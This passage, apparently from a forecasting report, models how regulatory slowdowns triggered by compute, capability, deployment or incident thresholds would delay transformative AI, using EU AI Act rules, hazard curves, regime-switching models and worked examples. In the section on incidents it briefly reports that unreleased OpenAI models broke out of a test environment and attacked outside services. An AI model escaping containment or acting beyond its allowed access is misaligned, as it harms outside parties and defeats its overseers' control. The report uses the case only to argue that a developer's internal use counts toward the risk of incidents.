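A developer whose model passes the European threshold must evaluate it, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, but can continue training, so the threshold alone has a brake factor close to 1. The powers that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026 could act as a brake. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting market access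 would slow deployment rather than development. The Commission also has limited capacity to use these powers, as its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Why a fixed compute threshold drifts away from capability

Better algorithms allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that estimates this improvement is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a capability that first took 10^25 operations to reach would take about 6 × 10^23, which is far below the threshold.

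Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Many of the methods improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would. The European rule counts some of this work, such as fine-tuning, but not the compute that a model uses when answering, which developers can also increase to get better answers.

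A compute threshold measures training compute but ignores software efficiency, the other part of effective compute. Suppose that in the running example, 10 of the 15 points a year come from more training compute and 5 from better software. Legislators want a brake at level 20, so they set the threshold at the amount of compute that today's software would need to reach that level. Capability reaches 20 in month 16, but the largest training runs do not reach the threshold until month 24, when capability is already at 30, the transformative level.

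The European threshold has the opposite problem, because leading models have exceeded it since at least GPT-4 in 2023. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how many more models would exceed it. They assumed that total compute for AI would grow about fourfold a year, estimated the share that would go into training, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

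| Threshold | Public models above it in April 2025 | Median projection | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | about 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest training run so far | not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The EU wouldn't have to supervise all of these models, because some developers will never offer theirs in Europe. But a small evaluation unit would still have many more to examine, and might take longer to find the dangerous ones.

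The relative threshold in the last row keeps the workload steady and fits the European Commission's explanation of systemic risk, which refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". It helps a regulator decide whom to watch, but it can't serve as a trigger for action because it would pick out about 15 models a year whether capability stood at 5 or at 25.

Developers often keep their compute figures secret. To find models trained with more than 10^25 operations, researchers at Epoch AI identified companies with enough hardware, then looked for benchmark scores as high as those of models known to exceed the threshold. European regulators do the reverse and infer capability from compute.

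### Deployment

Deployment can mean the share of people who use AI, the share of firms that use it, or the share of work tasks that AI does. These can be very different. If 60 out of 100 equally large firms use AI, each for 5 per cent of its tasks, deployment is 60 per cent by firms and 3 per cent by tasks. A trigger set at 50 per cent of firms would already have been reached, while one set at 50 per cent of tasks would still be far from being reached.

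AI companies know how much people use their own products, but outsiders mostly depend on surveys. Epoch AI has published polling on AI use from March and July 2026. In the running example, capability rises 5 points in the four months between two such polls, half the distance from the trigger level to the transformative level. Economic effects take longer to appear. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that AI was making some workers more productive, but that the effect was not yet visible in aggregate statistics.

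Sarma and colleagues argue that the right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should follow demonstrated capability, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Labour measures can follow effects such as job losses and wage changes, which governments can observe and respond to gradually. They add that this approach could fail if AI automated a large share of office work very quickly, so governments should build up retraining and unemployment insurance beforehand.

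Their argument about what governments should do also gives forecasters a reasonable first guess about what governments will do. Capability would mainly trigger security controls, including limits on training or release. Deployment would mainly trigger labour measures and rules about using AI in particular jobs, few of which would slow development. Widespread deployment could still slow development in some cases. IFP warns that a political backlash against disruption from AI could lead to a broad ban on new data centres, which has already been proposed.

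Deployment also trails capability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look far too late, but the 69-year gap between them shows how long a delay experts can imagine between capability and deployment.

Even a short lag between capability and deployment matters in the running example. Suppose the lag is a year, and governments act when deployment reaches the amount corresponding to capability level 20. If capability grows by 15 points a year, they act in month 28, four months after it reaches 30. At 7.5 points a year, they act in month 44, four months before it reaches 30. A deployment trigger can therefore delay a capability milestone only if progress is slow compared with adoption.

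### Totals, rates and single disasters

An incident index can be a running total, a recent rate or the severity of the worst single event. Suppose AI stops improving but continues to cause 50 incidents a year. The running total can only rise, reaching 200 after four years, so a trigger based on it will eventually go off even if nothing gets worse. The number of incidents in the past twelve months stays at 50, and it can fall if safeguards improve, which would give a government a reason to lift restrictions.

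A single severe event is partly a matter of luck. If each of those 50 incidents has a 1 per cent chance of being severe, the expected number of severe incidents is 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one within a year is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 per cent. The risk behaves like a per-month hazard, and a severe event can trigger a regulatory slowdown even when the recent incident rate is steady.

The number of recorded incidents depends partly on reporting rules, because the developer or the victim usually finds out about an incident first. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about theirs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If half of all incidents go unreported and a new law brings the rest to light, the recorded rate doubles even though AI is no more dangerous.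 A forecaster who uses recorded incidents therefore has to forecast reporting rules as well. A large disaster is harder to hide, though investigators may need time to establish that AI caused it.

Minor incidents would most plausibly lead to action against a particular product or company, such as a suspension of sales. A disaster might lead to a general moratorium. But incidents can also reduce later harm without a regulatory slowdown. Karnofsky gives the example that if criminals began using AI for fraud on a large scale, banks would probably invest more in detection, perhaps before the losses became very large.

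### Incidents as risk multiplied by use

The number of incidents depends on how risky each use of AI is and on how often people use it:

expected incidents a month = R(c) × U

Here R(c) is the average number of incidents per use at capability c, and U is the number of uses per month. R(c) can rise or fall with capability, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can do more harm, and people trust it with riskier work.

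Suppose people in the running example use AI 10 million times a month today, with one incident per million uses, and that use doubles every eight months. By month 16, when capability reaches 20, they use it 40 million times a month. If the risk at that level is two incidents per million uses, incidents have risen from 10 to 80 a month. Greater capability accounts for a factor of 2 and wider use for a factor of 4. Because incidents depend on both capability and deployment, a forecaster can't treat them as an independent third index. They are still worth counting because nobody knows the risk per use, R(c), in advance.

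If use grows independently of capability, faster progress makes an incident-triggered brake less likely to arrive before AI reaches the transformative level. In the formula, progress of 30 points a year brings capability to 20 in month 8, when people use AI only 20 million times a month. That produces 40 incidents a month, compared with 80 at the same capability under slower progress. The effect is smaller if more capable AI attracts users sooner.

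U should include the developer's own use. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, as IFP recounts. If U counted only public users, it would have been zero for those models.

### Three cases

Three hypothetical cases show how much the choice of index matters. In the first, a company uses a very capable model only internally, a million times a month, with 10 incidents per million uses. In the second, a billion people use a weak model 30 billion times a month, with 0.1 incidents per million uses. In the third, people use a fairly modest model 500 million times a month, with 0.2 incidents per million uses, and one of them is a disaster.

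| Case | Capability (trigger: 20) | Share of people using it (trigger: 10 per cent) | Expected incidents a month (trigger: 1,000) | Disasters (trigger: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful internal model | 28, brake | almost 0, no brake | 10, no brake | 0, no brake |
| Weak model with a billion users | 8, no brake | 12 per cent, brake | 3,000, brake | 0, no brake |
| Disaster at modest capability | 12, no brake | 1 per cent, no brake | 100, no brake | 1, brake |

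Internal models matter most for a forecast of the Automated Coder, since a company can reach that milestone without releasing anything. For an unreleased model, only the capability index triggers a regulatory slowdown, and only if governments know about the model. An index based on public benchmarks would omit it.

European law is unclear about models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exemption for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. But the definition of a general-purpose model in *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the act, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company that used a model only to automate its own AI research could plausibly rely on that exclusion.

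The weak model could fall below a compute threshold as well as a capability trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that answering the requests of a very large number of users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training did, and a training threshold does not count that compute. A trigger based on either deployment or the incident rate would set off a slowdown in this case. But the most likely responses are consumer protection and labour rules, which would barely affect when a capability milestone is reached.

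A disaster at modest capability is also realistic. The same article describes MegaSyn, a drug-design program that researchers repurposed to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known biochemical agents. A specialised program like this could do great harm while scoring low on an index of general ability. A trigger function based on capability alone would assign no chance to a regulatory slowdown after such a disaster, although that may be when a moratorium is most likely.

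A forecaster could give each index its own trigger function and add up the brake hazards. That would cover all three cases, but it could count the same political response twice. If governments act only after incidents, and incidents become more common as capability rises, a brake hazard estimated from capability alone already includes the response to incidents. In the running example, adding a separate incident hazard of 0.5 a year to the capability hazard of 1 a year would raise the chance of a brake before level 30 from 49 to 63 per cent, even though governments would be no more likely to act.

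## Gradual, threshold and regime-switching forms

After choosing an index, a forecaster still has to decide how the government response grows with it. The probability that a government imposes a brake can jump at one level of the index or rise smoothly, and so can the brake's strength. Governments can also lift a brake, and a model that allows for this has to track whether one is in force.

### Step, logistic and exponential hazards

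The running example has so far used a step, in which the brake hazard jumps from 0 to 1 a year at level 20. A step needs only two numbers, but it implies that a government with no concerns at level 19 is fully alarmed at level 20.

A logistic hazard replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve:

λ(c) = λmax / (1 + exp(−s × (c − m)))

Here λmax is the value that the hazard approaches at high capability, m is the midpoint (where the hazard is half of λmax), and s is the slope. As s becomes very large, the curve approaches a step at m.

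An exponential hazard rises by the same percentage with every point and has no maximum:

λ(c) = A × exp(k × (c − 20))

A is the hazard at level 20. If k is 0.2, the hazard doubles about every 3.5 points.

The table compares the step with a logistic hazard that has a maximum of 1 per year, a midpoint of 20 and a slope of 0.2. It also includes an exponential hazard with k = 0.2, whose cumulative total up to level 30 equals that of the step.

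| Hazard | Per year at level 10 | Per year at level 20 | Per year at level 30 | Chance of a brake before level 20 | Chance of a brake before level 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 48.7 per cent |
| Logistic | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 20.1 per cent | 50.5 per cent |
| Exponential | 0.04 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 8.5 per cent | 48.7 per cent |

Replacing the step with the logistic curve barely changes the chance of a brake before level 30. The curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, so it adds as much hazard between levels 10 and 20 as it removes between levels 20 and 30, and the only net increase is the small amount below level 10. But about a third of the cumulative hazard now falls below level 20, in the 16 months when the step allows no brake. The choice of form therefore matters little for forecasting whether a brake will come before level 30, but it does matter for forecasting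 when.

The two forms agree closely only because level 20 is well short of the transformative level. If the trigger level were 28, the step would give a 12 per cent chance of a brake before level 30, and a logistic curve with its midpoint at 28 would give 26 per cent. The logistic figure would be higher because the lower half of the curve would still add to the chance of a brake before level 30, while most of the upper half would lie beyond that level and have no effect on it.

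The exponential form concentrates the hazard at the end of the range, with 87 per cent of it in the last 10 points in the table's example. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan uses this form for the danger of catastrophe. The hazard per unit of capability grows ninefold over the modelled range, so three quarters of the total falls in the upper half. The exponential form is less suitable for a policy brake. If the table's example were extended to level 40, the hazard would be about 15 a year, which implies an average wait of less than four weeks for a moratorium. The logistic form avoids this because its maximum can represent the fastest a government can act.

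### A brake that tightens with capability

A forecaster can also treat the brake as certain and let its strength depend on capability. The simplest version follows the statistician Howell Tong's threshold autoregression, which models a time series with one equation when an observed variable is below a set level and another when it is above. In the running example, capability would grow by 15 points a year below level 20 and by 15 × b points a year above it, where b is the brake factor.

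Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, surveys such models and describes a gradual alternative, Timo Teräsvirta's smooth transition regression. It blends the two equations, using a logistic curve to shift weight from one to the other. For AI development this gives

pace = 15 × [1 − (1 − b) / (1 + exp(−s × (c − m)))]

where b is now the lowest brake factor, which applies at very high capability. With b at 0.2, a midpoint of 20 and a slope of 0.2, development runs at 90 per cent of its normal pace at level 10, 60 per cent at level 20 and 30 per cent at level 30.

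The choice of formula matters most when the brake factor gets close to zero. If the factor falls in a straight line from 1 at level 20 to 0 at level 30, capability approaches 30 ever more slowly but never reaches it. If the line ends at 0.1 instead, capability gets from 20 to 30 in about 20 months. A forecaster could therefore accidentally rule out transformative AI by drawing the line slightly too low.

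Some proposed regulations would produce a brake of this kind. One is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, which the AI Futures Project has proposed and Gan has modelled. Part of that hazard comes from operating the current system and part from each further gain in capability. A company must slow down until the total fits under the ceiling:

permitted pace = (ceiling × protection − hazard of operating) / hazard per point gained

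Protection is the factor by which safety research has divided both hazards. It equals 1 if there has been no such research. Suppose the hazard ceiling is 0.05 a month, operating the current system adds 0.02 a month, and each new point adds 0.04. The company may then gain 0.75 points a month. The normal pace in the running example is 1.25 points a month, so the brake factor is 0.6. If a more capable system raises the operating hazard to 0.03, the brake factor falls to 0.4. If safety research then halves both hazards, the permitted pace rises to 1.75 points a month, and the ceiling no longer slows development.

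In Gan's scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, the ceiling has no effect for the first 13 months. The underlying hazard rises so steeply that a smooth rule can look much like a threshold in practice.

A cap on speed, as in *Technology Speed Limits*, gives a brake factor equal to the cap divided by the unbraked pace. A cap of 10 points a year gives a brake factor of 0.67 if the unbraked pace is 15 points a year, and 0.33 if it is 30. A forecaster who modelled this cap as a constant factor of 0.67 would underestimate its effect if the unbraked pace rose above 15.

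### Switching between two regimes

Regime switching combines a brake hazard with a brake factor and also lets brakes end. The standard version comes from *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989), which treats economic growth as switching between distinct states. The simplest case has two states, expansion and recession, each with its own average growth rate and a fixed probability of switching to the other in each period.

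Using the official dates of American recessions, Hamilton calculates that the economy grows by an average of 4.5 per cent a year during expansions, and that an expansion has a 95 per cent chance of continuing into the next quarter. The average expansion therefore lasts 1/0.05 = 20 quarters, or five years. Fitting the model to GDP figures alone, without the official dates, gives very similar values, so the two states are not just a product of how economists label the data. In the 1989 paper Hamilton also found that a typical recession leaves output about 3 per cent lower permanently. A temporary regulatory slowdown could similarly leave AI capability permanently below its old path, unless development later caught up.

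For AI, the two states are unbraked development at the full pace and braked development at a fraction of it. But constant switching probabilities would make a moratorium as likely at level 5 as at level 25. *Regime switching with time-varying transition probabilities* (1993), by the economists Diebold, Lee and Weinbach, removes this restriction by letting the probabilities change. They use a logistic formula, as EViews' *User’s Guide*, the manual of a statistics program, explains. With capability as the variable that drives the switching, it becomes

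P(a brake starts this month) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × c)))

A similar formula, with its own α and β, gives the chance that an existing brake ends. If β is positive in the formula for starting a brake and negative in the one for ending it, higher capability makes brakes more frequent and longer.

The formula is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the odds that a brake starts in a given month are 1 to 24 at level 20 and double every 5 points, while the odds that an existing brake ends are 1 to 4 at level 20 and halve every 5 points.

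| Capability | Monthly chance that a brake starts | Monthly chance that a brake ends | Average length of a brake | Share of time under a brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 2 months | 2 per cent |
| 20 | 4 per cent | 20 per cent | 5 months | 17 per cent |
| 25 | 8 per cent | 11 per cent | 9 months | 41 per cent |
| 30 | 14 per cent | 6 per cent | 17 months | 71 per cent |

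The last two columns show what would happen over a long period if capability stayed at that level. At level 30 a brake is three and a half times as likely to start in a given month as at level 20, but the share of time under a brake is more than four times as high, because each brake also lasts longer.

This regime-switching model is the most realistic of the forms, but its parameters are the hardest to set. The switching alone requires four. Economists have often struggled to get sensible estimates of such parameters from decades of data, and the history of AI regulation is much shorter. Identifying the current regime is easier for an AI forecaster than for Hamilton, whose method must infer from GDP whether the economy is in recession, because a moratorium is usually public. An informal understanding between a government and a few companies might not be.

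### Hysteresis

A brake shows hysteresis if it switches on at one level of the index and off only at a lower one. Suppose a government imposes a brake when AI causes 100 serious incidents a month and lifts it when the number falls to 50. If the monthly count runs 80, 110, 80, 45, 80, the brake is in force only in the second and third months. The first and fifth months have no brake, even though their count is the same as the third month's. The model therefore has to record whether a brake is already in force as well as the level of the index.

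If a brake starts and ends at the same level, it could switch on and off repeatedly. With that level set at 100 incidents, counts of 98, 103, 97 and 104 would start the brake, end it and start it again within four months. Legislatures rarely reverse themselves that quickly, because repealing a law takes a majority and legislative time, just as passing it did. A law can therefore outlast the conditions that produced it.

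Capability hardly ever falls, so a brake that lifts only when it does may never lift. *Robust Technology Regulation* treats technology as irreversible, on the grounds that people can't unlearn how to build something. It also lists other ways a technology can become locked in, such as networks of users and the public release of AI models' weights. A brake that switches on at capability level 20 and off at level 15 is permanent if capability never falls, which the forecaster may not intend. To let the brake end, the model needs a different condition, such as fewer incidents, better safety research, an expiry date or a monthly chance of repeal.

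A forecaster who expects a permanent brake can set the chance of its ending to zero. Another option is a model that never returns to an earlier regime. Hamilton describes one by the statistician Siddhartha Chib, in which each regime lasts for a random time before a new one replaces it. It could represent regulation that moves from reporting rules to licences to a moratorium. However, Hamilton notes that it isn't clear how to use the model to forecast beyond the data. A forecaster can't infer the next regime from past ones without assuming how new regimes resemble old ones.

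### Thresholds from optimal stopping

Economists who study uncertain technologies have found reasons why a sensible regulator might act at a definite threshold. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is.

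For each sector, a planner compares the extra output from adopting now with the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the sector will be unable to abandon the technology, and the damage that would follow. The best rule is to adopt once the sector's potential damage is below a threshold, which rises as society becomes less worried about a disaster and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows.

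Each sector adopts the new technology all at once, but adoption across the economy is gradual because sectors with more potential damage wait longer. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, potential damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth slows adoption because it increases the damage a disaster could do, and because a short delay sacrifices little when growth is high.

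A forecaster should probably model a single regulatory decision as a step and the combined effect of many decisions as a smooth curve. Restrictions on using AI in medicine, law, schools and transport would probably arrive at different times, so together they would slow deployment gradually. Development depends on a few companies and the governments that oversee them, so a single decision could stop much of it at once.

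The model is weaker evidence that governments will start slowing AI development at a threshold. It allows each sector only two choices, the old technology or the new, so abrupt switching is partly an assumption. The planner also restricts the new technology from the start and relaxes the restrictions one sector at a time. This is the opposite of a trigger function, under which the governments in the running example permit everything until level 20 and then intervene.

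*Robust Technology Regulation*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models a company developing a technology that may be harmful. The company learns more about the danger than the regulator does and is more willing to take risks. The rule that performs best in the worst case leaves development untaxed up to a hard limit and forbids it beyond that, which is the sequence required for a trigger function.

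Below the limit, the regulator can rely on the company's caution. If a company that likes risk has learned enough to want to stop, a more cautious regulator with the same information would want to stop too. The company's optimism is less reliable, because each month without a disaster may make it slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to persuade the regulator. The regulator can't tell this weak optimism from well-founded confidence. A gradually rising tax may fail to stop a weakly optimistic company, while a hard limit stops it along with companies whose confidence is well founded.

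The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. As it learns more, it moves the limit up or down. Even if governments followed this rule exactly, a forecaster could not know the trigger level in advance without knowing what regulators would learn.

The sharp limit on capability is the best rule when information comes only from developing the technology further. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the same two economists, also allows for learning by waiting, which turns that limit into a cap on the speed of development. A regulator who expects to understand existing systems better in a year has a reason to slow development now and decide later whether to stop it.

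The case for a hard limit rests on proofs, which are linked to actual governments by an analogy with regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had introduced sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Sandboxes show that governments like to contain a new product while they learn about it, but not that they will halt a whole technology at a fixed level, since a company can usually leave a sandbox by complying with the ordinary rules.

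Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about individual AI systems. They find that taxes do not give the best outcome because regulators can't observe what developers expect. The best policy is to either release a system immediately or test it in a sandbox, and to release or withdraw a tested system depending on the results. Because the regulator makes one abrupt decision for each system, a slowdown based on this policy is better modelled as a per-step hazard than as a single threshold.

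### Thresholds from institutional friction

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that policy changes abruptly because institutions resist change, an explanation that doesn't assume governments choose well. A new law has to get legislators' attention, survive committees and win a majority, and each stage makes action harder. Governments therefore ignore many small problems until the pressure is strong enough to overcome this resistance, and then change policy a great deal at once.

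In the running example, a government without friction would tighten its rules every month to keep up with the monthly gain of 1.25 points. A government with a lot of friction might act only when its rules were 20 points out of date, so it would do nothing until month 16 and then make the whole adjustment at once. Both governments would have equally strict rules in that month, but only the first would have slowed development before then.

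If governments responded in proportion to many independent signals, yearly changes in their budgets would follow a bell curve. Budgets in many countries instead show a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would produce. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, examined several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that friction increased at later stages of policymaking in all three. If AI policy follows this pattern, speeches and hearings will respond to AI progress fairly smoothly, while binding restrictions will come in bursts.

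Friction may not be the only cause of abrupt policy change. *Why are policy agendas punctuated* contrasts it with cascading, in which politicians and other actors imitate one another until a small change becomes an explosive one. The paper notes that earlier studies did not separate the two. Under friction, the chance of a brake depends on how much pressure has built up, whereas under cascading one country's moratorium could quickly lead to several others, even if capability had barely changed. A forecaster who expects cascading should therefore raise the brake hazard everywhere after the first brake.

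This evidence supports abrupt responses better than it supports any particular trigger level. Policy can also change abruptly because events do, as when a government spends heavily after an earthquake. Abrupt changes can loosen or tighten regulation, since long-accumulated frustration with slow growth could lead to sudden deregulation of AI and long-accumulated fear could lead to a sudden moratorium.

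### A sharp threshold at an unknown level

Both arguments leave the forecaster expecting a sharp response without knowing where it will come. Suppose governments will impose a brake at one definite level, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 40. If capability has reached c without a brake, the threshold must lie in the remaining 40 − c points. The chance that the next small gain reaches it is therefore

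μ(c) = 1 / (40 − c) per point

This per-step hazard is 5 per cent a point at level 20 and 10 per cent a point at level 30. At the start, the chance of a brake before level 30 is 20/30, or 67 per cent. If capability reaches level 20 without a brake, the chance of a brake before level 30 is 10/20, or 50 per cent.

That is close to the original step's 49 per cent, but it stays at 50 per cent when the pace doubles, while the step's figure falls to 28. Faster progress alone can't avoid a sharp threshold of unknown position, because capability still has to pass through every level where the threshold might be.

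The hazard of a regulatory slowdown rises with each capability point gained without one, because this forecaster is sure that a threshold exists below 40. A less confident forecaster might assign a 30 per cent chance to governments never acting.

| Capability reached without a brake | Hazard per point if a threshold certainly exists | Hazard per point with a 30 per cent initial chance of none | Updated chance that governments will never act |
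|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 20 | 5.0 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 30 | 10.0 per cent | 4.4 per cent | 56 per cent |

This forecaster also treats a lack of response as evidence that no response is coming. If governments have not acted by level 30, the chance that they never will has risen to 56 per cent, and the hazard of a response is less than half what it would be if a threshold certainly existed. A small initial doubt about whether governments will ever act therefore matters more as capability rises without a response.

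The same method works for other beliefs about the threshold. If f(c) is the probability density of the threshold at level c, and F(c) is the chance that it lies at or below c, the per-step hazard is f(c) / (1 − F(c)). A bell-shaped density centred on level 20 can give a hazard that follows a logistic curve. A smooth curve can therefore represent either a gradual government response or a sharp one at an unknown level, and the two differ when progress accelerates. If the pace doubles, the logistic per-month hazard described earlier gives a 30 per cent chance of a brake before level 30, down from 50.5, while an uncertain threshold gives the same chance as before. A forecaster who draws a smooth curve should decide which of the two it represents.

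### A hazard that falls again

In all these forms, the regulatory response grows or stays constant as AI improves, but it could also weaken at high levels of capability. By then, hospitals, banks and armies might depend on AI so heavily that restricting it would do obvious and immediate damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

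Growing confidence could have the same effect. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best tax on using the new technology rises with the damage it could do and falls as people stop expecting a disaster. The tax eventually falls to zero if learning is fast enough compared with the technology's growth. With the parameters of their numerical example and growth of 2.6 per cent, their formula gives a tax that starts falling immediately, at about 1.4 per cent a year. A real government might relax its rules for the same reason, which would be a mistake if the most dangerous systems were still to come.

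In the running example, suppose the brake hazard is 1 a year from level 20 to level 25 and then falls linearly to zero at level 30. The chance of a brake before level 30 drops from 49 to 39 per cent. The difference is larger after level 30, because a brake that hasn't arrived by then is still likely under the original step but will never arrive under the declining hazard.

Dependence on AI grows with deployment rather than capability. If capability rises twice as fast but businesses adopt AI no faster than before, economies will be less dependent on it at each capability level, and the hazard should start to fall at a higher level. At 30 points a year, the chance of a brake before level 30 is 22 per cent if the hazard starts to fall at level 25, and 28 per cent if it starts to fall at level 30. Slow adoption would therefore offset a small part of the reduction in the chance of a brake that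 faster progress brings under a per-month hazard.

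## How a brake changes the shape of the forecast

A brake delays AI by making each point of capability take longer to gain, so the length of the delay depends on how fast AI was progressing. A model with a trigger function therefore moves the forecast later and also changes how far apart the early and late dates are. It can also give some probability to AI never reaching the transformative level.

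### Adding up the time spent at each level

Under a brake, capability rises by g(c) × b(c) points a year, where g(c) is the unbraked pace and b(c) is the brake factor at level c. A small gain dc then takes dc/(g(c) × b(c)) years, and adding up these times gives the arrival time:

T = ∫ dc / (g(c) × b(c)), adding up from today's level to the transformative level

In the running example, suppose governments are certain to impose a brake factor of 0.25 at level 20 and keep it in force. The first 20 points take 1.33 years at 15 points a year. The last 10 take 2.67 years at 3.75 points a year, so AI arrives after 4 years instead of 2.

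The brake concentrates probability between the trigger level and the transformative level, because the time AI spends near a level is inversely proportional to its pace there. Each point takes 0.8 months below the trigger level and 3.2 months above it. At a random moment during its rise from 0 to 30, AI has a one-in-three chance of being between levels 20 and 30 without the brake, and a two-in-three chance with it.

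If a brake arrives at random or ends after a set time, b depends on more than capability, and the forecaster needs a Monte Carlo simulation with a separate b for each run.

Engineers forecast when products will wear out in much the same way. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 15 telecommunications lasers, which need more current over time to give the same light. The current rises in roughly a straight line, with a different slope for each laser, and a laser counts as failed when the increase reaches 10 per cent. Replacing the lasers with possible futures for AI, and the slopes with rates of progress, gives a simple timeline forecast.

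Clark and colleagues warn that different failure thresholds can produce very different distributions from the same paths. A triggered brake makes the choice of threshold even more important, because a brake triggered at level 20 has no effect on when AI reaches level 19 but can delay level 30 by years. Two forecasters who agree on everything except which level counts as transformative could disagree greatly about how much regulation matters.

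### Capability on a given date, and the date of arrival

Suppose that the forecaster considers paces of 10, 15 and 30 points a year equally likely, and that the certain brake at level 20 stays in force above level 30. The table compares this brake with a fixed two-year delay.

| Pace (points a year) | Arrival, no brake | Arrival, brake factor of 0.25 above level 20 | Arrival, fixed two-year delay | Capability after three years, no brake | Capability after three years, with the brake |
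|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 6 years | 5 years | 30 | 22.5 |
| 15 | 2 years | 4 years | 4 years | 45 | 26.25 |
| 30 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 90 | 37.5 |

The brake and the fixed delay both move the average arrival from two years to four. The fixed delay leaves the gap between the earliest and latest dates at two years, but the brake doubles it to four. The brake delays the slowest case by three years and the fastest by only one, because slower development takes longer to get through the capability levels where the brake applies.

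By contrast, the brake narrows the distribution of capability on a given date. After three years, the three cases are 60 points apart without the brake and only 15 points apart with it. Just after that date, two of the three are between levels 20 and 30 with the brake, while all three have passed 30 without it. With the brake, two cases are in that range from month 16 until the end of year four, whereas without it there is never more than one.

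Readers can easily confuse these two distributions. A forecaster who expects a brake should be more confident about how capable AI will be in three years, and less confident about when it will reach level 30. There is no contradiction, because both answers come from the same paths. As long as capability never falls, the two are linked by the formula that engineers use for wear:

P(arrival by date t) = P(capability on date t is at least 30)

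After three years, one case in three has reached level 30, so the chance of arrival by then is a third.

A brake spreads out the arrival dates because slower progress turns a small uncertainty about capability into a larger uncertainty about time. Suppose the transformative level turns out to be 32 instead of 30. The extra 2 points take 1.6 months at the unbraked rate of 15 points a year, and 6.4 months with the brake. Slow progress has this effect whatever its cause. In a reply to a reader of its model, the AI Futures Project explained that uncertainty "gets smeared out over more years in the right tail", partly because computing power and human research labour grow more slowly further into the future.

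The brake lengthens arrival times more if it is stronger or starts at a lower level. In this example, it multiplies every arrival time by (20 + 10/b)/30, where b is the brake factor. A factor of 0.25 doubles the times, while 0.5 would multiply them by 1.33 and 0.1 by 4. If the brake started at level 25 instead, a factor of 0.25 would multiply them by only 1.5.

A complete halt of fixed length doesn't spread the arrival dates further apart. If governments stopped development for exactly two years whenever capability reached 20, the arrivals would be 5, 4 and 3 years, the same as under a fixed delay. Capability would still cluster at 20, since two of the three cases would be halted there just before and just after year three. A forecaster who is certain that a complete halt will happen, and knows how long it will last, can therefore add a fixed delay to the arrival dates without losing anything.

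So far, each case has progressed at a steady pace. Shao and Wang (2012), in *Boundary crossing probabilities for diffusions with piecewise linear drifts*, study a process that also fluctuates at random but whose average pace changes once it passes a threshold. They apply it to wear in machines, but the same mathematics can describe a brake that starts at a trigger level. Their method requires the pace to change continuously, so a sudden brake would have to be modelled as a very steep but continuous drop in pace.

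Random fluctuations spread arrival dates out further. For a process with a constant average pace, the standard deviation of the time needed to cover a given distance is proportional to the pace to the power −1.5. If the fluctuations stay as large as before, cutting the pace to a quarter multiplies the standard deviation by eight. If the brake slows the whole process, fluctuations included, the same cut multiplies it by four.

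### A brake that may never come

In the first example, the forecaster knew that a brake would come but was unsure of the pace. Now suppose the forecaster knows the pace is 15 points a year, and that once capability passes level 20, a brake with a factor of 0.25 arrives at a hazard rate of 1 per year. Without a brake, capability takes eight months to rise from 20 to 30. There is a 51 per cent chance that no brake arrives in that time, in which case AI arrives after exactly 2.0 years.

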